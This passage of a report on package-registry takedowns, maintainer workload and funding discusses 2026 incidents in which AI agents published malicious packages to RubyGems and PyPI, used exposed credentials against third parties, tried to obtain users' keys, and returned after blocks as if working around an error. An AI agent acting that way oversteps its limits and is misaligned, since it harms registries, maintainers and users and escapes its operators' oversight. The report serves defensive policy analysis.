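Some harmful packages will get past account checks, publishing limits and scanners, and registry staff then have to withdraw them. Blocking a package takes seconds, but finding everything else from the same source, warning people who already have a copy and correcting mistakes take much longer. If an agent published the package, someone also needs to reach the agent's operator, because the agent may try again.

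### Tools and their side effects

| Tool | What it does | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Yanking | Withdraws one version | Some registries still supply the version to users who ask for it |
| Quarantine | Blocks installs while staff investigate | Can make safe older versions unavailable too |
| Deletion | Removes the files for good | Destroys evidence and may free the name |
| Account suspension | Stops an account from publishing | The victim of an account theft can't publish a fix |
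| Credential revocation | Makes a key or token useless | Honest automated releases that use it fail |
| Name block | Stops anyone from registering a name | A later, honest project can't use it |

On PyPI, unlike on RubyGems, package managers still install a yanked version if the user requests that exact version, so a project whose lock file names it will get it. Yanking on PyPI therefore suits a broken release better than a malicious one.

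PyPI can quarantine suspected malware. Socket quotes PyPI as calling this "non-destructive", and staff can lift the quarantine if the package turns out to be harmless. PyPI also publishes each project's status in machine-readable form, so package managers can warn users, and mirrors (servers that keep copies of a registry) can detect a quarantine.

Deleting a package can let an attacker take over its name. According to secure.software, when an author deletes a PyPI project, its name becomes available to others, and attackers watch for popular names. CNCF TAG Security's *RubyGems Package Overwrite Flaw* describes a 2022 flaw that let anyone remove certain gems and republish them under the same names with altered code. Registries should block reuse of the names of removed malware. npm usually does this by putting an empty placeholder under the name.

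Revoking a stolen key leaves the thief's earlier changes in place. RubyGems (2026) explains that anyone holding one of its old-style keys could add or remove a gem's owners and set up trusted publishers. A thief who had registered their own build workflow as a trusted publisher could therefore keep releasing new versions after staff revoked the key. Adlam advises maintainers to replace the key and check for unexpected owners, publishers and versions.

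### Who reports and who decides

| Service | How to report | Who decides | How to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | A button on the project's page; an API for selected reporters | Staff, or an automatic quarantine when trusted reporters agree | Contact staff |
| npm | A form on the package's page | Staff and the publish-time scanner | Appeal, which npm may offer when it blocks a release |
| RubyGems | Email to the security team | A security engineer, with a second opinion in doubtful cases | Contact staff |
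| Hugging Face | A report option on the repository's page | Staff; the malware scanner only warns | Contact staff |

PyPI's report button asks for a reason and a link to the suspicious code (PyPI, 2024). The link saves staff from searching the whole package, but an agent could produce thousands of plausible reports in the same format. Staff could give more weight to people whose earlier reports were right, as PyPI does with its trusted reporters.

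None of the four services appears to promise to decide appeals within a set time. A delay matters little to someone who uploaded a test package, but a company whose product depends on a blocked package may lose money every hour it waits.

### From report to appeal

A full takedown has eight steps:

1. Take the report and confirm that it identifies a particular package and version.
2. Quarantine the package, or only the suspect version if the earlier ones are safe.
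3. Save the files, account details, network addresses and login records.
4. Look for sibling accounts, meaning others that the same person or agent controls.
5. Remove the confirmed packages, suspend the accounts, revoke their credentials and block the names.
6. Publish an advisory in a shared database, listing the affected versions and what the code did.
7. Notify people who downloaded the package and, if staff can identify them, the agent's operator.
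8. Hear any appeal, and restore the package if the removal was wrong.

RubyGems already does part of this. Haught's *How RubyGems.org Protects Our Community's Critical OSS Infrastructure* describes how staff verify a flagged gem, remove it, record their reasons and sometimes block similar names.

Step 3 comes before removal because investigators may need the files months later. Kitts and colleagues traced the May flood to OpenAI entirely from publicly available packages. If every copy had disappeared in May, outsiders could not have compared the packages with the traces on the German wiki. A registry can hide files from package managers and still give researchers access to them. PyPI (2024) considered giving approved researchers access to quarantined files but shelved the idea because its system for controlling such access wasn't ready.

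### How long removal takes

Published times measure different parts of the process.

| Case | Time | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's agent-framework, PyPI | About 55 minutes | First malicious upload to removal |
| Claude's package, PyPI | About 1 hour | Publication to automatic removal |
| LiteLLM, PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | Upload to quarantine |
| telnyx, PyPI | 3 hours 42 minutes | Upload to quarantine |
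| Two-thirds of PyPI's malware reports in 2025 | Within 4 hours | Report to response |
| Credential-stealing gems, RubyGems, 2025 | 3 to 8 days | Detection to removal |
| finch-rust, Rust's registry | 10 days | Time on the registry |

In the LiteLLM case, PyPI says it received the first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and quarantined the package 1 hour 12 minutes later. If the 119,000 downloads came at a steady rate, about 56,000 happened after somebody had reported the malware. Faster scanning would have led to an earlier report, but only a faster response to reports would have shortened the delay between report and quarantine.

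PyPI automatically quarantined telnyx, a library for phone and messaging services, because enough trusted reporters had flagged it. This took 1 hour 57 minutes from the first report, longer than with LiteLLM. Automatic quarantine works while staff are asleep, but it still depends on reporters looking at the package. Without it, reports can wait a long time over holidays. PyPI (2024) recorded one that waited about 6,000 minutes, or just over four days, around the Fourth of July weekend.

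RubyGems says its own systems detect 70–80% of the gems it removes, but that figure doesn't show how quickly gems are detected or removed. In the 2025 case in the table, those systems flagged the gems on 20 July. RubyGems first said that staff began removing them immediately, but in Haught's later timeline, nearly all the removals fall between 23 and 28 July. A registry should publish the times of upload, detection, report and removal separately, so that outsiders can see where the delay is.

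### Many accounts, and agents that come back

In 2025, RubyGems removed about one malicious or spam package a week, according to Haught. By 13 May 2026 it had yanked more than 500 packages from the flood, almost ten years' worth at that rate. A procedure designed for single packages won't work at this scale. At one minute each, staff would need more than 33 hours to look at all 2,000 packages in the flood.

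Staff can instead group packages by shared code, names, upload times and network addresses, then read a few from each group. Socket also found RubyGems credentials written into the scripts of the packages in the flood, so staff could look up which accounts the credentials belonged to and what else those accounts had published. None of these signs is conclusive by itself. Students at one university may share a network address and a course template, so staff should quarantine a suspected group and check it before deleting anything.

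Even a careful search can miss related accounts. By 28 July in the 2025 case, RubyGems had removed nearly all the gems it knew about, but on 7 August Socket reported 16 more from related accounts.

Agents may return after staff have removed all their packages. According to Constantin, the 83 packages of 18 June arrived within three hours, although RubyGems had blocked the accounts behind the May flood. A human attacker who loses hundreds of accounts may give up, but an agent may treat the removal as another error to work around, and a new agent with the same task may not know about the removal.

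Registries should therefore watch for the same pattern for several weeks after a takedown. When they reject an upload, they could tell the agent that staff have blocked the activity and ask it to stop and notify its operator. Some agents would ignore the message, but sending it takes almost no work and might reach an operator whom staff can't identify.

### Advisories and notices

Removing a package from a registry doesn't remove it from the machines of people who have installed it. They may learn of the problem from an advisory database such as OSV, which collects reports on packages in many registries in one format that security tools can read. A company can then check its software against all of these reports.

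These entries can arrive late. OSV's *MAL-2026-7573* (2026) covers a gem from the flood with a timestamp for 12 May in its name, but the entry was published on 7 July, eight weeks later. OSV's *MAL-2026-8187* (2026), on another of the agents' gems, was published six minutes after that. The entries' numbers are 614 apart, which suggests that someone filed hundreds at once. A company that checked its machines against OSV in June would have missed both gems. The delay probably did little harm because so few people installed the gems, but it would matter for a widely used package like LiteLLM.

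Rust's registry, crates.io, will always publish an advisory when it removes a malicious package, but will write a blog post only if people were using the package or attackers were exploiting it (Harvey, 2026, *crates.io*). Earlier posts had mostly covered packages that nobody appeared to use. This policy would suit a large wave of agent packages, since readers would miss the important announcements among 2,000 others.

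Notifying individual users is much harder because people can usually download packages without an account. Download counts don't show how many people need a warning. PyPI's *Malware Distribution and Domain Abuse* (2024) reports that a malicious package called yocolor had 116 downloads, many of them by mirrors. The mirrors' operators still need a warning, because a mirror may keep supplying the package after the registry removes it. Companies also keep private copies, so Adlam tells Ruby teams to check their mirrors, caches and container builds.

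The most practical notice is one the package manager displays when it finds a removed package on a user's machine. It should say whether the code ran at installation or only when a program used it, and which credentials to replace. Users should replace them from a clean machine, or the malware may steal the new ones too.

### Who told whom

Operators have sometimes learned of an incident after the registry or hub did, and sometimes said nothing until outsiders published their findings.

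| Incident | Who noticed first | Operator's notice to those affected | When the operator's name became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems flood, May 2026 | RubyGems and Mend.io, 11–12 May | None reported before September | 11 September, after outside research |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 20 July | 21 July, from OpenAI |
| Claude's PyPI package, 2026 | PyPI's automated systems | 27 July | 30 July, from Anthropic |

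OpenAI confirmed its part in the flood on the day Kitts and colleagues published their findings, and said it was in touch with RubyGems to review the incident, according to Geo News' *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, say researchers* (2026). Nobody outside OpenAI knows when the company first traced the packages to its agents.

There is more evidence that OpenAI kept quiet about the German wiki. Nolan (2026) writes that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and that unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. This doesn't prove that OpenAI also knew about RubyGems, but it weakens the assumption that an operator will come forward once it knows about an incident.

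In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI says its security team found the activity, while Hugging Face's team had separately detected and stopped it. OpenAI later identified other third parties whose exposed credentials its agents had used. Hugging Face might not have found all of them from its records, so an operator needs to keep searching for others affected even after the registry has dealt with the attack.

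Anthropic acted quickly once it began reviewing its evaluation runs on Thursday 23 July. It found three incidents by the next day and notified the three affected organisations on Monday. But the earliest incident dated from April, and the two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything themselves. Anthropic also notified PyPI, though it doesn't say when. Its July account doesn't mention contacting the owners of the other 14 systems that ran the PyPI package.

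Those few days over the weekend matter less than the weeks or months before them. If Anthropic had checked its logs daily, it could have told the security company to change its stolen credentials soon after the model gained access.

### What registries could ask of AI developers

Registries could ask companies that run large numbers of agents for four things. The first is a contact who answers at any hour and has the authority to stop an agent. When PyPI removed the package, it could have had such a contact stop Claude's model immediately, whereas an address that staff read on Monday morning would not have helped.

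A contact is useful only if staff know which company to call, so developers also need to make their agents' traffic recognisable. They could sign requests, or give registries a confidential list of the network addresses their agents use. Unlike signing, the list can cover traffic from a test system that nobody expected to reach the internet, but it fails when agents work through someone else's server, as they did through RubyDoc.info.

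Developers should also keep logs searchable by package name, file hash, registry address and time. RubyGems could then have sent a few package names to the main AI companies on 12 May and asked whether their agents had uploaded them. The companies would have searched their own records, so RubyGems would not have needed to see confidential prompts. Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs shows that a large search can produce results within a day. But the logs would have to cover everything. Geo News reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September, so either the incident happened after the July review or the July review missed it.

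The fourth request is prompt notice. A reasonable rule would have the operator send a first message within 24 hours of finding that its agent had published something harmful, and a fuller account within three days. The first message should list the packages and accounts, say whether the agent has stopped, and identify any stolen credentials. It could stay confidential while staff clean up. An operator that nobody has identified has a strong reason to wait, because disclosure brings bad publicity that silence may avoid. A voluntary promise to give notice is therefore least reliable when registries don't know who runs the agent, which is also when they most need the notice.

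### What the law requires

Current laws on advanced AI require developers to report incidents to governments. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the largest models 15 days to report critical safety incidents to a state office. Neither law requires them to tell a registry. SB 53 defines such incidents mainly by death, injury or an increased risk of catastrophe, so a flood of junk packages would probably not count.

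Political pressure has not led OpenAI to release the logs either. On 2 September, the US congressman Greg Casar told the company in a letter that its reply to his questions about the July incidents was insufficient, partly because it had not released the logs he had asked for (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

AI developers and registries don't appear to have any public agreement that covers all four requests. A registry could require notice in its terms of service, but the operators in both 2026 incidents had not set out to use the registries. A separate agreement that the main AI companies sign in advance would cover such accidents better. Several registries could negotiate it together, so that a small one wouldn't have to approach each company alone.

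### When the registry is wrong

Haught says that about 95% of the gems RubyGems' systems flag turn out to be legitimate. If RubyGems automatically removed every flagged gem, it would remove about 19 legitimate gems for every malicious one.

Removing a popular package can break software whose developers have never heard of it. In March 2016, a developer withdrew left-pad, his 11-line JavaScript package, from npm during a dispute over another package's name. Thousands of projects depended on it, often through several other packages, and their installations began to fail. npm restored it after about two and a half hours. A mistaken removal by registry staff would have the same effect. A lock file doesn't prevent the failure, because it records which archive to fetch but doesn't contain it. Companies with their own copies of the package can keep working.

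A false alarm can also spread beyond the registry. In May 2023, Google Safe Browsing, which browsers use to warn people about dangerous sites, flagged all of rubygems.org as malware. Pingoru's *RubyGems incident* (2023) says the cause was apparently an incorrect flag on a gem in the family of Metasploit, a security testing tool. The incident affected Chrome, Safari and Firefox users and lasted more than three hours. RubyGems had to work with Google to lift the block, so registries should know in advance whom to contact at the services that reuse malware reports.

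Advisory databases also need a way to withdraw advisories. OSV's *MAL-2026-4628*, about the npm package open-agents-ai, now points to a folder for withdrawn reports. Keeping the entry and marking it as withdrawn lets security tools correct their copies. If it were deleted, some tools could keep blocking the package indefinitely.

The most useful safeguard is to quarantine only the suspect version. When an attacker takes over a popular package, the earlier releases are usually safe, so dependent projects can go back to one of them. PyPI describes quarantine as applying to a whole project, which makes sense for a package that was malicious from the start but disrupts more users when an attacker has hijacked an established one. A second person should review any permanent removal of a package with many dependents, but the first quarantine shouldn't wait for that review.

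Publishers also need enough information to object. A takedown notice should name the package and the blocked versions, quote the lines of code that caused concern, and say whether the block is permanent and how to appeal. It should leave out details that would help an attacker evade the scanner, such as the exact rule that matched.

Someone who didn't make the decision to remove a package should hear the appeal, within a day if other projects depend on the package. An agent can write appeals endlessly, so the registry should accept only one per removal unless the publisher has new evidence. If the publisher is a declared agent, its owner should file the appeal. Undeclared agents will pose as ordinary publishers, so staff will have to judge their code as they would anyone else's.

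If an attacker hijacked a genuine package, staff should restore it only after its maintainers have regained control. PyPI worked with the LiteLLM and telnyx teams to replace their tokens and remove the malicious releases, and both projects then adopted trusted publishing.

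## What the measures cost maintainers and registry staff

Most of the people these measures protect pay nothing for them. Maintainers do the work unpaid, and non-profit registries use staff time funded largely by grants and donations. A registry can announce a rule in an afternoon, but thousands of volunteers may each need several hours to follow it.

### The measures side by side

Nobody appears to have measured most of these costs. The delays in the table come from registries' rules and figures, while the set-up and working times are estimates.

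| Measure | Set-up | Work each time | Delay to users | Newcomers lost | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory second factor | Under an hour | Seconds per login | None | A few | Publishers; staff when someone loses access |
| Trusted publishing | About half an hour per package | Almost none | None | Almost none while it is optional | Maintainers |
| Publishing limits | None for publishers | None below the limit | Days for a very large release | People with many packages to publish at once | Registry staff, who also grant exceptions |
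| Scan before release | None for publishers | An appeal if the scanner is wrong | Usually 5–15 minutes on npm | People whose first package it wrongly blocks | Registry staff |
| Staged publishing | Minutes per package | Up to 10 minutes per release | Until a maintainer approves | Almost none | Maintainers |
| Cooldown | One setting | None | Three to seven days | None | Security companies and early users |
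| Model screening | An hour or so for the operator | Thousands of test prompts | Days or weeks | People with no time for the paperwork | Hubs and operators |
| Project policy and full review | Several hours | About an hour per pull request | Until the review ends | Many, if the project closes to outsiders | Maintainers |
| Quarantine and removal | A written procedure | Minutes to hours per case | None, unless staff are wrong | Very few | Registry staff |

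Registries have made the most progress on identity checks. RedMonk notes that checking what a package does is slower, more expensive and harder to automate than checking where it came from. A registry short of money therefore has good reason to start with identity checks, where publishers do much of the work.

### How maintainers took to the new rules

Some maintainers resisted compulsory two-factor authentication at first. In 2022, PyPI told the maintainers of its most downloaded projects, which it labelled "critical", that they would need it, and Google offered them free security keys. Markus Unterwaditzer deleted his package atomicwrites and uploaded it again to remove the label, but the deletion also removed old versions that other projects relied on. He complained that the rule used his free time to help companies meet their own compliance requirements.

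PyPI went ahead with compulsory two-factor authentication and later extended it to all users. By the end of 2025, more than 52% of active users had a second factor that resists phishing, according to PyPI. Its staff resolved 2,221 account recovery requests that year. If each took half an hour (an assumed figure), that was about 1,110 hours, or more than half a full-time job. Not all of these requests involved a lost second factor, but a registry that requires one needs someone to help users who lose it.

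Trusted publishing is optional. In 2025, 17% of uploads to PyPI included attestations, not far below the share that used trusted publishing, so most maintainers who switched to trusted publishing seem to have got attestations too. npm does not appear to have published comparable figures for staged publishing, so it is hard to tell whether maintainers dislike it or haven't tried it.

### Workload and burnout

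Maintainers were struggling before agents arrived. Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real* reports an older survey in which 22% of maintainers had quit a project and another 36% had considered it. Competing priorities and loss of interest were more common reasons than burnout, and 38% said the pay didn't make the work worthwhile. According to It's FOSS's *Open Source Developers Are Exhausted, Unpaid, and Ready to Walk Away*, 60% of maintainers are unpaid. The article summarises a report by the psychologist Miranda Heath, which lists lack of pay and excessive workload among six causes of burnout. Heath describes her work on the website of the Open Source Pledge, a campaign for companies to pay maintainers.

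There is less evidence on what AI has added. The Python Software Foundation's *Everything Security at PyCon US 2026* (2026) describes a discussion among a handful of maintainers at the foundation's conference in May. They said security reports used to take up about 20% of the time spent on a project and now took "almost all" of it. People who choose to attend a security session probably have more of this work than most maintainers, so their estimate is cause for concern but doesn't show how much time maintainers spend on average.

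Pull requests can also arrive in bursts. Maintainers of Kyverno, a tool for enforcing rules on server clusters, once received 20 in 15 minutes, according to CNCF, the foundation that hosts the project. One maintainer found the number discouraging before reading any of them.

Pull requests may be getting longer. In *How much AI can a maintainer get away with using without losing their humanity?* (2026), a maintainer reports that the median pull request to one project grew from 29 changed lines in 2024 to 44 in 2026. If review time rises in proportion, reviewing the same number of requests now takes about 50% longer.

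### The teams behind the registries

The Python Software Foundation (PSF), the non-profit that runs PyPI, has a budget of about $5 million a year and 14 staff, according to *The PSF has withdrawn a $1.5 million proposal to US government grant program* (PSF, 2025). Four of those staff supported PyPI in October 2025, and a grant paid for one of them, the safety and security engineer Mike Fiedler.

PyPI's security inbox received 451 messages in May 2026, about 306 of them malware reports. The Python Software Foundation's *PSF Meeting Minutes for June 10, 2026* (2026) record that about 80 reports were still waiting at the end of the month because Fiedler had spent much of it at conferences. A colleague was the only person on call during the PSF's conference and had to deal with PyPI problems overnight.

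This backlog did little harm to users because PyPI had automatically quarantined 173 of the 233 reported packages, and only their removal had to wait. Trusted reporters submitted 209 reports that month, and none were false alarms.

PyPI's workload is growing faster than its team. OpenSSF's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026), a joint statement by the organisations behind the main registries, says PyPI gained 130,000 packages in 2025 and nearly 900 a day in 2026, a pace that would add more than 300,000 in a year. The PSF was trying to hire two more engineers in June, but its board chair wrote that month that the foundation could not continue on its current path without "meaningful changes".

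RubyGems is in a weaker position. Ruby Central announced this year that it was in "real financial jeopardy". It parted with its executive director and chief financial officer, and board members took over some of the work as volunteers. Masiero, in *Ruby Central*, traces the crisis to the loss of a major sponsor, Sidekiq, in 2025.

Arko (2026), in *Ruby Central's Destructive Legacy*, says six of the seven RubyGems operators are gone, including himself. He is hardly a neutral source, since he is in a legal dispute with Ruby Central, but he names all six. Even if some left on good terms, the registry faced a difficult year with a much less experienced team.

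RubyGems costs relatively little to run. Ruby Central's *RubyGems.org Funding Model* estimates that about 110 supporters paying $2,500 or $5,000 each, or between $275,000 and $550,000 in total, would cover a year's operations and maintenance. Several companies donate the servers and network services. About 60% of Ruby Central's 2024 budget came from grants, which usually pay for a particular project and may not be renewable.

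GitHub does not appear to publish npm's budget or staff numbers. GitHub is part of Microsoft and can pay for npm out of its other business, so it has less excuse than the non-profits for leaving work to volunteers.

### One volunteer's year

Suppose a volunteer maintains five packages, makes 40 releases a year and receives six agent pull requests a week, or 312 a year. The budget below leaves out the volunteer's own coding and pull requests from people. It rests on these assumptions:

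- An ordinary release takes 15 minutes.
- Without a project policy, the volunteer looks at each agent request for 10 minutes, then merges or closes it.
- Setting up a second factor and trusted publishing takes three hours in the first year.
- Approving a staged release takes 10 minutes.
- The registry's scanner wrongly holds 1% of releases, and each appeal takes two hours.
- Writing and updating a policy for all five projects takes eight hours.
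- A full review takes one hour, including questions to the contributor.

| Hours per year | No measures | Registry measures only | Registry measures and full project review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary release work | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Agent pull requests | 52 | 52 | 312 |
| Publishing security set-up | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Staged approvals | 0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Appeals | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Project policy | 0 | 0 | 8 |
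| **Total** | **62** | **72.5** | **340.5** |

The registry measures add 10.5 hours a year, or about 12 minutes a week. Full project review adds another 268 hours a year, or more than five hours a week.

The total depends most on how long a full review takes. If each review takes two hours instead of one, the total rises from 340 hours to about 652, whereas doubling any of the other times, or the scanner's error rate, adds no more than 10 hours. The number of requests matters just as much, because the review hours are the number of requests multiplied by the time for each. A maintainer who wants to save time should therefore start by reducing the number of full reviews. If a six-minute first look rules out four of the six weekly requests, the total falls to about 164 hours, although the maintainer may reject some useful fixes.

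An OpenSSF official estimated that each security report takes two to eight hours. One report a month would therefore add 24 to 96 hours a year, far more than all the registry measures combined.

The volunteer gets little in return for the registry measures, because nearly all the benefit goes to the people who install the packages. If there were a 1% chance each year that someone would steal a publishing token, and cleaning up afterwards took 40 hours, measures that prevented every theft would save the volunteer an average of 24 minutes a year.

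### Where the money comes from now

AI companies have become important donors. In March 2026, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants for open-source security from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two of its programmes, OpenSSF and Alpha-Omega, manage the money. Alpha-Omega also funds Fiedler's job at PyPI.

The Python Software Foundation (PSF) told its members that Anthropic has separately given it $1.5 million over two years. That is equivalent to about 15% of the foundation's annual budget. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic backs Python Software Foundation security work with $1.5 million*, the plans include tools that automatically review every package uploaded to PyPI. The PSF had sought the same amount from the US government for similar work, but withdrew because the terms would have barred it from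 running diversity programmes. Anthropic gave another $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation (2026), which hosts many widely used projects.

The PSF values the donated services it receives from Fastly, whose network delivers PyPI's packages, at about $4.5 million a year, nearly as much as the foundation's entire budget. Their agreement runs for five years from 2024. Other suppliers renew their donations annually, and losing a critical one could cost the PSF tens of thousands of dollars a month while it switched to a replacement.

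Individual maintainers receive much less. *Coming soon* (Perham, 2026) describes a fund that Perham started with $100,000 after his company, Sidekiq, stopped sponsoring Ruby Central. More than 40 projects applied, and eight received between $2,500 and $20,000. At an assumed $50 an hour, the volunteer's 340 hours would be worth about $17,000, so only the largest award would cover them. The $12.5 million would pay about 735 such volunteers for one year.

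### Who should pay?

Registries can do some of this work with far less labor than maintainers would need. A change that saved 10 minutes for each of the 50,000 PyPI projects with trusted publishing would save over 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. RubyGems' yearly operating costs are about equal to the value of the time given by 16 to 32 volunteers like the one in the example. But the non-profit registries need more money to take on more work, and no registry can decide whether a project wants a new feature.

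Agent operators cause the extra load and are often best placed to prevent it. In May, RubyGems' small team had to clean up after OpenAI's agents, and at least six of the agents' packages tried to obtain other users' keys, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI agents linked to RubyGems abuse campaign, researchers say* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have paid RubyGems for the clean-up, although it contributed to the Linux Foundation's $12.5 million.

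Charging operators for each incident would be difficult because staff often don't know who operates an agent. A fee for declared agents would discourage operators from declaring them. Large AI developers could instead pay a yearly contribution based on how heavily their agents use registries, and cover the costs of any incident they confirm. They could estimate that use from their own logs, but registries would need some way to check the figures.

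Companies that build products on free packages have the money to help keep those packages safe and a direct interest in doing so. OpenSSF's statement calls for them to become paying customers. The PSF already offers organisation accounts with paid features and plans to charge corporate publishers for higher quotas. Depending on a few companies is risky, as Ruby Central found when Sidekiq stopped sponsoring it. Sponsors may also gain influence. Arko points out that two of Ruby Central's five board members work for its sponsors Gusto and Thoughtbot. Many small contributions would be safer than a few large ones, though they take more work to collect.

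Registries could charge users, who benefit most directly. OpenSSF expects registries to serve more than 10 trillion downloads in 2026, so a charge of one ten-thousandth of a cent per download would raise about $10 million. But registries would have to identify and bill people who can now download without an account, including students and volunteers. The PSF has ruled out making users pay for PyPI. It asks them instead to keep copies of packages they have downloaded, because automated systems often fetch the same files repeatedly.

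Companies should pay registries' ordinary running costs, since they profit from the registries and can afford to. AI developers should pay for the load their agents add. Neither payment would help the volunteer in the example much unless some of the money paid for reviewers' time or went toward reducing the number of requests.

### Taking work off volunteers

Second factors, trusted publishing and staged approvals all create work for maintainers that mainly protects other people. Registries should keep these measures but make them quicker to use. If an approval page showed exactly what had changed since the last release, the volunteer might need two minutes instead of 10, which would save more than five hours a year. Skipping approval for releases that look routine could let malicious ones through, because the malicious TanStack releases came from the project's usual workflow and would have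 looked routine.

Companies that require second factors for their own compliance could pay for security keys and for the staff who restore lost accounts. Registries could also set up trusted publishing automatically when a maintainer connects a repository, with one confirmation for all five packages.

Someone needs to check security reports before they reach volunteer maintainers. Ruby Central's *Strengthening Security for the Ruby Ecosystem* describes a team, funded by Alpha-Omega, that looks for flaws in widely used gems and confirms they are real before telling maintainers. The team reported five flaws in June, according to Arko. The team could help more if it also checked reports from strangers.

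Projects can set their own limits. A new security policy for CPython, the main implementation of Python, puts the well-being of the people who handle reports above any one report's technical merit and lets them ban reporters who repeatedly ignore the rules. A small project could copy this policy in a few minutes, although maintainers at the Python Software Foundation's conference couldn't yet tell whether such documents reduce the number of bad reports.

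Takedowns have become less disruptive for maintainers too. In May, PyPI gave its staff a way to quarantine a single bad release and leave the rest of a project available. A maintainer whose account is hijacked no longer has to explain to users why the safe versions have also disappeared.

Full review of agents' pull requests is the hardest work to shift from maintainers to others, because only people who know a project can judge what belongs in it. A company that wants its agents to contribute could pay a maintainer to review their work, or lend the project an engineer who already knows the code. If it does neither, the maintainer can reasonably leave the requests unread.
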